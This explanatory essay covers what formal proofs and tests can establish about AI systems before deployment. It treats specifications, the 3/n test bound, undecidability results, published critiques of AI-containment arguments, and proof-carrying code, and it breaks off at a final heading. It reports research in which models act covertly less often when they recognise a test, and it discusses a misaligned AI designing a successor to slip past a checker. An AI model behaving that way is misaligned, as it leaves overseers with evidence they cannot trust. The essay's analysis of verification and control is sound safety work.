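# What formal proof can and cannot establish about an AI system before it is deployed

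## What a proof about a program says, and what a test says

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a program meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers, including inputs nobody has tried. Chip makers use it on circuit designs, and software engineers have used it on compilers and operating-system kernels. Because the proof is ready before the program first runs, the method is relevant to a decision that AI developers are beginning to face. When an AI system proposes a new version of itself or builds another AI system, someone must decide whether to accept this successor before it runs. The evidence for that decision now comes mostly from tests. A successor could also come with a different kind of evidence called a certificate, which is a proof or other machine-checkable evidence that the successor has a stated property. Whether a certificate could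 replace the tests depends on what a proof and a test each establish.

The decision is now a practical one because AI systems already do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which does not define a "contribution" and uses internal data that no third party has verified. People still choose the goals, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but human review will become the bottleneck if engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that the company does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive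 frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

### One small program

Take a function, `largest`, that receives a list of whole numbers and returns the largest of them. It holds on to the first number as its candidate, reads the others one by one, and swaps the candidate whenever it meets a bigger number. To prove anything about this function one first needs a specification: a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. A natural first attempt is

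result ≥ list[i], for every position i in the list.

The function satisfies this. So does a program that ignores the list altogether and returns 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the greatest value that a 64-bit integer can hold. One could prove that this useless program meets the specification, and there would be no mistake in the proof. What the specification lacks is a second clause:

result = list[i], for at least one position i.

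The result must also occur in the list. Only one number can satisfy both clauses. If r and s both did, then r ≥ s, because s is in the list and r is at least as large as every number in it. For the same reason, s ≥ r, so r and s are equal.

The specification still has gaps. An empty list has no largest element, so the specification must also require the input list to contain at least one number. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, uses the standard terms, preconditions for what must be true of the input and postconditions for what must then be true of the output. There is another gap if the function can change the list. A program could overwrite every entry with zero and return zero, and both clauses would be true of the changed list, so the specification has to refer to the list as it was at the start. The specification also doesn't cover running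 time or whether the function sends a copy of the list to somebody else, and a proof establishes nothing about matters the specification leaves out.

The proof for `largest` rests on one statement about its loop: after the function has read the first k numbers, the candidate is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. This holds for k = 1 because the candidate is the first number. Suppose it holds for some k. If the next number is bigger than the candidate, it becomes the candidate, and it is bigger than everything before it. Otherwise the old candidate stays, and it is at least as large as the new number too. Either way the statement holds for k + 1. At the end of the list, k equals the list's length, so the statement matches the specification. This short argument covers lists of every length, whereas testing every list of exactly ten 64-bit numbers would take 2^640 runs,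 a number with 193 digits.

Nobody needs to trust the author of a formal proof. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule of logic, and a program called a proof checker confirms that it does. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, and the core of the checker, called the kernel, is fewer than a thousand lines of code in some checkers. This is important when the proof was written by an AI system whose honesty is itself in doubt.

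A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and decides whether to accept the program. It is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the specified property, and complete if it accepts every program that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For example, a verifier for functions that find the largest number in a list might only be able to check loops that keep track of the largest number so far. It would reject a function that correctly finds the number by sorting the list and returning the last element, so it is incomplete, though it can still be sound. Someone deciding whether to approve a successor system can tolerate an incomplete verifier, which rejects some good systems, more easily than an unsound one, which accepts some bad ones. No verifier can be sound,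 complete and guaranteed to give an answer for every program, because most questions about what programs do are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly for every program.

For neural networks, the choice between complete and incomplete methods depends partly on the size of the network. Dolcetti and colleagues explain that complete methods give exact answers but do not scale to large systems. Incomplete methods replace the network with a coarser description that is easier to analyse. They can produce false alarms, but they never miss a real violation. A verifier may also run out of time and return "unknown", which a cautious developer has to treat as a rejection.

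Every proof about a program depends on a trusted base that it does not prove: the checker, the compiler that turns the program text into machine instructions, the runtime and the hardware. For example, suppose a programmer changes the comparison in `largest` from "new number > candidate" to "new number − candidate > 0". The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, and a proof that treats the numbers as mathematical integers works for both. But on a machine with 64-bit integers, the second version returns −1 for the list −1, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, because the difference is one more than the machine can represent and wraps round to a large negative number. The proof's reasoning is valid, but it assumes arithmetic that the machine does not perform. Checkers can also contain errors, and programmers have found and fixed some in the kernels of Lean, Rocq and HOL Light, three widely used proof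 systems.

### Code, weights and effects

Somebody wrote `Largest` line by line, but only part of an AI system is written that way. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera passes images to a neural network, which picks out vehicles and pedestrians. A controller uses the network's output to decide when to brake. The car then slows down, or fails to, on a road with other people on it. Someone might try to verify the controller's code, the network as a mathematical function, or what happens on the road, and "verified" means something different in each case.

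The controller is ordinary code, and so is the software that loads a language model, records its actions and determines which tools it may use. Specifications for such code look much like the one for `largest`. A specification could require that the controller sends the brake signal whenever the reported distance falls below a given value, or that no command from the model reaches the network unless its destination is on an approved list. The proof is laborious because the program is large, but all the concepts involved have definitions.

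The neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a long list of numbers, up to hundreds of billions of them in a large language model. Nobody chose these numbers individually. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them in a huge number of small steps to give better outputs on the training examples. To use the network, a computer performs a forward pass. It converts the input, an image or a piece of text, into numbers. It then multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. In a language model, the last layer produces a score for each possible next piece of text. The computer uses these scores to pick a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

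The program that carries out a forward pass can be short, and one can specify exactly which multiplications it performs and in what order. A proof that it performs them correctly holds whether the weights make the network drive carefully or recklessly. To learn how the network will drive, one has to treat it, weights included, as a function and ask whether every input of a certain kind leads to an output of a certain kind. This is a well-formed mathematical question, but the kinds are hard to define. Two clauses are enough to define "largest", but nobody has a formula that separates all images of pedestrians from all other images. Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property called robustness, which means that the label stays the same if one alters a given image slightly, within stated limits. Robustness is worth having, but a network that robustly labels a pedestrian as a lamp post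 also satisfies it. For systems that generate text, Dolcetti and colleagues find it harder even to identify the properties that one would want to prove.

People ultimately care about how the car behaves on the road. A specification for the whole system might require that the car always keep a minimum distance from every person. Proving this requires the code, the weights and a world model, which is a mathematical description of things such as the brakes, wet asphalt and how pedestrians behave. The proof holds only relative to that description. Few verification methods cover the entire chain from data to deployed system, according to Dolcetti and colleagues, who insist that a system is safe only if all its components and all the interactions between them are safe. Their example of the need for safe interactions is the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI applications use outside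 tools and data. It connects very different components, and an attacker may exploit those connections.

The same division applies when an AI system helps build its successor. If it rewrites the program that runs the successor, the change is ordinary code, and a certificate for it could resemble the proof for `largest`. If it designs a training run, the result is a new set of weights, and the hard part is writing a specification for them. A certificate for the rewritten program is not evidence about the weights, even if the two are delivered together.

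### What a run of clean tests establishes

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the correct answer. A single mismatch refutes the claim that the program is always right, while a match shows only that it is right on that input. Tests also check things that a proof does not cover. They run the compiled program on a real chip and so exercise the trusted base too, which means that the list that broke the subtracting version of `largest` would have exposed the fault at once. Tests also catch bad specifications. Anyone who runs the 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 program on the list 3, 1, 2 will notice that the specification is missing a clause, and specifications for real software have such errors too.

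To get from the inputs that testers tried to those they did not, one needs statistics. Suppose the system fails with some fixed probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%; for any higher failure rate, a clean run of that length would be rarer still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for small p, approximately

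p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Three hundred clean trials thus support a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and if one failure turns up among them the tester needs about 4.7 million in all to support the same bound.

One in a million is not an especially strict standard, since a service that handles a hundred million requests a day would still fail a hundred times a day at that rate. Three million trials are practical for short questions, taking five weeks at one per second. For an AI agent that works on a task for eight hours, they amount to 24 million hours of operation, or a hundred days with ten thousand copies running at once. The count also restarts with each new version, because the earlier trials tested a different one. Proofs have a milder form of the same weakness. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that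 verification has to be done only once unless the model changes. A system that keeps modifying itself would therefore need to be verified repeatedly.

The 3/n rule holds only if testers notice every failure. This is less safe to assume when a model does the judging, as in Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks, which rely on another instance of Claude to judge success. The rule also depends on two other conditions.

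One assumption is that the testers' trials are drawn the same way as the inputs in deployment. If users send kinds of requests the testers didn't imagine, the bound applies to the wrong set of requests. It also gives no assurance against an opponent who chooses inputs deliberately. For example, a version of `largest` might work perfectly except on lists that begin with one particular 64-bit number. Three million random lists would have roughly a one in six trillion chance of revealing the flaw, but whoever planted the number could trigger it at will. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail at the line of code that treats that number differently, however rarely the number comes up.

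The other condition is that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. `Largest` always meets this condition, because a list in a test looks like any other list. But a language model receives text, and the text of a test often looks artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Those models are now more than a year old.

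Recognising a test matters if the system then behaves differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in two OpenAI models. It reported causal evidence that the models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more when it did not. For a system like that, three million trials without a failure bound the failure rate under test but not in deployment, and running more trials does not help if the system can recognise those as tests too. A theorem covering every possible input would hold on test inputs and real ones alike, but somebody would first have to define "takes no covert actions" as precisely as "the result occurs in the list".

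## Undecidability theorems and the programs they leave open

Even if someone wrote that definition of a covert action in a formal language, without gaps, no program could read an AI system's code and report correctly, in finite time and for every possible system, whether the system meets the definition. This follows from theorems that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. Several papers have concluded from these theorems that nobody can verify, align or contain advanced AI. The theorems are beyond dispute, but they cover less than some of these papers claim.

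### Halting and harm

The halting problem is to decide, for any program M and any input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Turing proved that no algorithm gives the correct answer in finite time for every such pair. Suppose an algorithm D did. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as an input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts on its own text. G loops for ever if D answers yes and stops if D answers no. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D answers about it, so D is wrong about this pair and cannot exist.

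Rice extended the result to almost all semantic properties, meaning properties of what a program computes. A partial computable function is one that some program computes, though the program may never answer on some inputs. Let P be a set of such functions. If P contains some but not all of them, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes belongs to P. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and a checker can easily decide whether that text is shorter than a thousand lines.

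Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns only the answers a program returns, while safety also depends on what the program does along the way. A direct argument covers such actions. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program B with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w, without passing any of M's actions to the outside world.
2. Delete the user's files.

If M halts on w, B goes on to the second step and deletes the files. Otherwise B never reaches that step, so B is safe exactly when M never halts on w. Writing B only requires pasting M and w into a template. Anyone with an algorithm that decided the safety of every program could therefore solve the halting problem by applying it to B. The same argument works for any other forbidden action.

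This rules out a universal decider, but a developer might settle for certificates. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that these have a similar limit. Suppose a checker accepted some certificate for every safe program and none for any unsafe one. To find out whether M halts on w, one could run M on w while trying every possible certificate for B in turn. Either M halts or the checker accepts a certificate for B, so the search always ends with the right answer, which contradicts Turing's theorem. Every sound certificate scheme therefore misses some safe programs.

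It is easier to certify that a program is unsafe. If B deletes the files, the certificate is the number of steps it takes to do so, and a checker can confirm it by running B for that many steps. For some requirements, compliance and violation are both hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. A request that has gone unanswered for a year might still be answered tomorrow, so watching the program cannot confirm a violation either.

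Programs whose safety is hard to prove can look ordinary. For example, a program might check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test, but proving that it never opens the safe would mean proving the conjecture.

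The best-known application to AI uses a program like B. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) define the harming problem as deciding whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans. Containment means allowing the run exactly when it will not harm them. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans in finite time. Running an arbitrary M before that operation reduces the halting problem to the harming problem, and they conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

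Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no container can block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A container that blocks every harmful run and some harmless ones would be consistent with the theorem. If harm came from a single recognisable operation, a guard could let the program run and block only that operation, though real harms are seldom so easy to recognise. The proof does not depend on intelligence, because an ordinary programming language with a delete command meets the same assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues also state Rice's theorem too broadly. They apply it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), which would include its number of states, even though these can be counted.

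### Safe programs that a theory cannot prove safe

A developer who gives up on a universal method can still look for a proof for each system separately. This approach also has a limit, which comes from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Take a theory whose theorems a program can list one by one. If the theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and includes enough arithmetic, then there is a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel's own proof needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser later removed.)

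For software, the unprovable statement can be that a particular program is safe. Call the theory F, and let Q be a program that searches all the proofs in F for a proof that Q itself is safe. If it finds one, it deletes the user's files. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can refer to its own text in this way. Suppose F did prove that Q is safe. Then Q would find the proof after finitely many steps and delete the files. F includes enough arithmetic to prove the outcome of any finite computation, so it would also prove that Q deletes the files, and F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore contains no proof that Q is safe. Q then searches forever without deleting anything, so it is safe. Pérez-Acle uses a similar construction to show that the safe programs a checker misses need not be enormous, since every sound checker fails to certify some safe program of about its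 own length.

The previous paragraph proves that Q is safe, given that F is consistent. This proof does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because F cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who accepts that F is consistent can add this as an axiom and certify Q, but the same construction then gives another program that the stronger theory, if consistent, cannot prove safe.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this difference in what one may assume to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. An AGI has a non-zero chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. In the simplest case, the system A always gives a verdict, and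 the proof uses a program that runs A on the program's own text. The program loops forever if A reports that it always terminates, and otherwise stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot report that the program terminates, so the program stops. Humans who trust A can follow this argument and so solve a problem that A cannot.

The theorem holds for these definitions, but it depends heavily on the definition of AGI, which disqualifies a system for missing a single problem even if it outperforms people at everything else. Humans can solve this problem only because they may assume that A is safe, whereas A would make that assumption false by acting on it. A program that consulted a human expert and then did the opposite would put the expert in the same position. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.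 For someone deciding whether to run a successor, the theorem means only that a sound verifier must reject some programs that were built to contradict it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an inaccurate account of these limits. It claims that anyone reasoning about AGI faces a dilemma. First-order logic, whose variables stand for individual objects such as numbers, has a complete set of proof rules but supposedly "does not contain" Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Second-order logic, which also has variables for sets of numbers, can describe the whole numbers fully but has no complete set of proof rules.

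This is wrong about Peano arithmetic, which is a first-order theory. It expresses the principle of induction as an infinite list of first-order axioms, one for each formula. First-order axioms cannot describe the whole numbers uniquely, because they are also true of structures that contain extra, "non-standard" elements. A statement that is true of the ordinary numbers but false in one of those structures has no proof from the axioms, which is how a theory can be incomplete even though the logic's proof rules are complete. The error does not affect Gödel's theorem, but it makes the choice look harsher than it is, because the proof for `largest` needs only first-order arithmetic.

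### What the theorems leave open

Turing's and Rice's theorems show that no single algorithm can be right about every program, but they do not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. The proof for `largest` establishes a semantic property of one program for infinitely many inputs, and no theorem rules out similar proofs for much larger programs. Gödel's theorem does apply to particular programs, but only relative to a fixed theory.

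A verifier that is sound but incomplete can still certify restricted kinds of programs. Großmann accepts this in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), where "not solvable" means that reliably building or certifying an aligned system is generally infeasible across open-ended conditions of use. The computational part of the argument relies on theorems from earlier papers, which Großmann describes as worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The paper's other main arguments, that human values do not define one fixed target and that individually aligned systems can cause harm together, do not depend on computability.

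A limit on time or memory removes undecidability. To decide whether a program deletes files within T steps, a checker can run it in a sandbox for T steps. If the program has no time limit but only m bits of memory, and receives nothing from outside, it can be in at most 2^m states. If it runs for 2^m steps without deleting anything, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. However, running that many steps can take far too long. With m = 80, or ten bytes, a checker that performed a billion steps a second would need up to 38 million years.

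A checker that reads the code can often answer much sooner, but not for every program. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict reached well within the time limit T is wrong. Pérez-Acle uses this to prove that a checker which is right about every program must spend about T steps on some of them. Panigrahy and Sharan give a version for systems that may abstain. In their version, a human has a short proof that a particular program does not halt within T steps, but a safe system must abstain on that program unless the system runs for nearly T steps itself.

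Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is not typical and comes from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is only partly reassuring, because a successor is not a random program, and a misaligned AI system might have designed it to get past the checker. A sound checker that is allowed to reject programs is still safe against such a design, but its developers will have some programs rejected and will spend time looking for proofs.

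Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite hardware does not solve the problem, citing a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure if the language has at least one symbol for a relation between two things. The proof represents a program's run as a finite table and constructs a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. If each finite structure represents a hardware configuration, one can check a safety property for any single configuration, but no general procedure can certify properties across configurations of every size.

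This objection has the same limits as the one from Rice's theorem. A developer can usually set a maximum size for the hardware, which leaves finitely many configurations, although checking them all may be impractical. Even without a maximum, particular sentences can be proved for every size, just as the proof for `largest` covers lists of every length.

### One forward pass and an agent in a loop

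Whether these theorems apply to a language model depends on how much of the surrounding system one includes. A single forward pass through a fixed network, with an input of fixed size, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, treat this as a special case. They describe the desired behaviour with a judge function J, which takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. A model M has what they call inner alignment if

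J(i, M(i)) = True, for every input i.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether a given judge would accept every output. But a network whose input has L bits can receive only 2^L different inputs, so one could in principle settle the question by running the model and the judge on each of them. This is infeasible for text, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^5000 possible prompts of a thousand tokens each. Methods that analyse many inputs at once avoid some of this work, but checking finite networks is still hard in the worst case.

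An agent runs the model repeatedly. Between passes, ordinary software carries out the model's commands with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, saves notes to memory and adds the results to the next input. If the agent can run code, it can run B. Without limits on time and memory, it is therefore undecidable in general whether an agent will ever delete the user's files, even though every forward pass is finite. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., *Scientific Reports*, 2025) recommends building in a limit, such as a counter that forces the system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

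Safety can be undecidable even for programs that halt on every input. For example, a program could read a number n, simulate M on w for n steps, and delete the user's files if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if M never halts on w, so deciding whether it is safe would again solve the halting problem. The inputs need a limit as well, as in the example of the single network, which accepts exactly L bits. An agent that makes k passes and reads b bits from outside before each pass can receive 2^(kb) different input sequences, which is finite but usually far too many to check.

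Melo and colleagues also describe a design that needs no search. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and substitutes a stock reply that the judge accepts if the judge rejects the output. Every released output then satisfies J, whatever the weights are, as long as the model and the judge both halt. This would be useful for successors, because a developer could replace the weights without proving anything new about them. But someone has to write the judge, and it can assess only the input it is given. A judge that checks one email at a time could approve twenty messages that together amount to a fraud.

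### Modifications that come with a proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017. According to Gumbau Mezquita, he used it loosely, to mean that nobody can completely verify a proof, a piece of software or an intelligent agent's behavior. He was especially concerned about a regress in which every verifier needs another verifier. Gumbau Mezquita tries to make the idea precise and extend it to systems that modify themselves.

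The central theorem concerns a modification rule Φ that takes the current system's program x and returns the next version's program, Φ(x). It assumes that Φ depends only on the function x computes, not on how x is written, and that at least one safe system has an unsafe successor. It also assumes that a program that never returns an answer is unsafe, and that its successor is too. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of x.

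The theorem does not apply to a system that accepts only modifications already proved safe. Suppose that each proposed version must come with a proof of its safety, and that a sound checker examines the proof. If the checker accepts it, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old version continues to run. No safe system then has an unsafe successor, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. If the original system is safe, all its descendants are too, and nobody has to predict which modifications it will propose.

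Gumbau Mezquita calls this arrangement proof-carrying code and objects that checking each new version has no general guarantee of correctness. But a sound checker does guarantee correctness for every version it accepts. It may still fail to accept a particular safe modification, because the proof is too long, nobody has found it, or it does not exist in the chosen theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the relation between an agent and a proposed change when verification controls whether the change goes ahead, and it also relies on self-referential programs. Under this kind of control, a sound checker must reject some programs that never misbehave. For example, a program like Q would misbehave only after the checker accepted it, so the checker has to reject it, and it therefore never misbehaves.

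The paper's own example also contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion about systems without such a check, which is that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe even when the current one is known to be. In the example, "safe" means that a program returns an answer for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that answers on input 0 at most. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question here is whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes is known. The conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, a harmless system might store a program M and an input w, and the rule might turn it into B. Predicting whether its successor is safe would then require solving the halting problem.

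A proof requirement protects later versions of a system only if it remains in force after each modification. Either the specification must require every new version to keep the proof checker, or the checker must run outside the system, where the system cannot alter it. Otherwise, the first accepted version could remove the checker. Löb's theorem creates further difficulties if a system must reason about whether to trust its successor's proofs.

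The regress of verifiers is less serious for proofs than suggested by Gumbau Mezquita, who assumes that an adequate supervisor for an AGI must itself be a self-modifying AGI, which would then need its own supervisor. A proof checker with a kernel of a thousand lines does not modify itself and need not be as capable as the system that wrote the proof. People still have to trust the kernel and the hardware it runs on, but the chain of verifiers ends there.

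Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, and that some system will always misbehave outside that part. In the underlying theorem, a verifier observes the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. This describes testing well, since tests could miss the fault in the version of `largest` that fails only on lists beginning with one secret number. A proof checker instead reads the program's text and a proof, which are both finite but can establish what happens on infinitely many inputs.

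### Programs designed to be verified

Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued for building provably safe AI systems. Omohundro responds to arguments from the halting problem by saying that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, since engineers can design their systems to make verification possible. Similarly, Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if two components always return a number between 0 and 1, so does a component that takes their average. Engineers can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

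Critics reply that the system may lose its generality under such restrictions. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and mention train scheduling as an application. A superintelligent machine, in their view, needs powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a language that can express any computation. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and defines general systems partly by their capacity for unrestricted self-modification, so generality and certification conflict almost by definition.

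People can verify programs written in general-purpose languages, which can express any computation. `Largest`, for example, is easy to verify in such a language. Proof is also possible for programs whose inputs vary widely. A compiler has to handle an endless variety of programs, and engineers have verified compilers because they could specify how the machine instructions must relate to the program text.

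But the restriction has drawbacks. If an agent runs whatever code its users supply, its developers cannot expect a correct verdict on every piece of that code, and must refuse some of it or limit what it can do. Neural networks pose another problem, because training sets their weights without aiming to make them easy to reason about. The undecidability theorems do not measure how much usefulness a developer would lose by insisting on proofs. Pérez-Acle shows that a sound scheme of certificates misses infinitely many safe programs, but does not establish how many of them anyone would want to run.

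Pérez-Acle therefore suggests requiring less of a gatekeeper. It must admit some programs and refuse others, and it may admit or refuse the rest. If the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict, it can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A developer choosing a successor has an easier task, because the developer doesn't have to admit every safe candidate. One useful successor would be enough, if somebody can produce a valid proof for it.

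## Proof-carrying code: the producer supplies the proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described a method they called proof-carrying code, which leaves the search for a proof to whoever supplies the program. They were addressing a problem in operating systems, where an application sometimes needs to run its own code inside the kernel, the part with unrestricted access to memory (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). One example is a packet filter, which examines each packet of data arriving from the network and selects the ones the application needs. Filtering inside the kernel avoids passing unneeded packets to the application, but a faulty filter could overwrite anything in memory. The usual protection was to check the filter's memory accesses while it ran, which slowed it down.

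In Necula and Lee's design, the producer supplies the code and the consumer, here the operating system, runs it.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes a program and computes from it a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the machine code.
4. The consumer computes the verification condition again, from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
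5. If so, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no checks during the run.

The policy consists of the procedure that computes the verification condition, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code. To define safety, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary processor that works like the real DEC Alpha, except that it tests every memory access and stops at a forbidden one. They prove that a program with a provable verification condition never attempts a forbidden access, so the real processor can skip the tests and still behave the same way.

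### A loop that adds up an array

Suppose the producer supplies this program, where the array `a` has n entries numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
return s
```

The policy is that the program may read `a[i]` only if 0 ≤ i and i < n. The precondition is n ≥ 0.

The verification condition is computed backwards from the end of the program, by working out what must be true before each instruction for everything afterwards to be safe. For an assignment, the procedure replaces the variable in the condition with its new value. For a read, it adds the policy's condition on that read. In a loop this would go on forever, so the producer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof for `largest` also used a loop invariant, and here 0 ≤ i is enough.

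At the end of each pass through the loop, the invariant 0 ≤ i must hold again. Before the instruction `i := i + 1`, this requirement reads 0 ≤ i + 1. The line above it reads `a[i]`, which adds 0 ≤ i and i < n. The program enters the loop body only when i < n, and the invariant holds at that point, so the verification condition is

(1) if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0;

(2) if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i, i < n and 0 ≤ i + 1, for all i and n.

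Formula (1) means that the invariant holds before the first pass, and (2) means that each pass reads only inside the array and preserves the invariant. Formula (1) is true because zero is at least zero. In (2), the first two conclusions repeat the assumptions, and the last follows because i + 1 is greater than i, which is at least 0. On a real machine, i + 1 could wrap round to a negative number, but here i < n makes i + 1 at most n, which the machine can represent. Necula and Lee's rules describe machine arithmetic, so a proof under such rules would have to include this last step.

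If the programmer had written `i ≤ n` by mistake, the producer would have to prove that i ≤ n implies i < n. This is false when i = n, so no proof exists. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works through a similar assembly-language loop that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop's invariant states what type of data two of the registers hold.

### Altered code and altered proofs

The consumer doesn't have to trust anything the producer sends, including the invariant. If the producer claimed the invariant i = 0, formula (2) would require 0 = 0 + 1, and the proof would fail. For the same reason, the consumer doesn't need the producer's compiler and theorem prover to be free of errors.

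The safety guarantee also holds if somebody alters the package on the way. Changing `<` to `≤` in the code changes the verification condition that the consumer computes, so the old proof no longer proves it. An altered proof is either invalid or still a valid proof of the right formula, and therefore harmless. But if an attacker changes `s + a[i]` to `s − a[i]`, the verification condition stays the same and the consumer accepts a program that returns the wrong sum. The program still reads only inside the array, which is all the policy requires. A consumer who wants the right sum has to add it to the policy as a postcondition.

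A digital signature would reveal this change, but it only identifies who approved the code. Necula and Lee point out that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### Four packet filters

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language. The policy followed the BSD Packet Filter, a standard mechanism at the time. A filter could read only the packet and a small scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It could jump forward but not back. This rules out loops, so every filter terminates and none needs a loop invariant. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

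| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded at their university. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster than the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets its filters and checks them as they run, and about twice as fast as filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3. They were also about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations.

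The last comparison is the best measure of how much run-time checks slow the code, because Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same assembly code. The other two also reflect the difference between hand-tuned assembly and an interpreter or compiler. Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter's faster execution made up for that time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

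Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, took five to ten seconds to find each proof, though a programmer sometimes had to add a new fact about arithmetic to it. They also tried a 39-instruction program that uses a loop to compute a checksum for IP packets. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand.

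### What the consumer still has to trust

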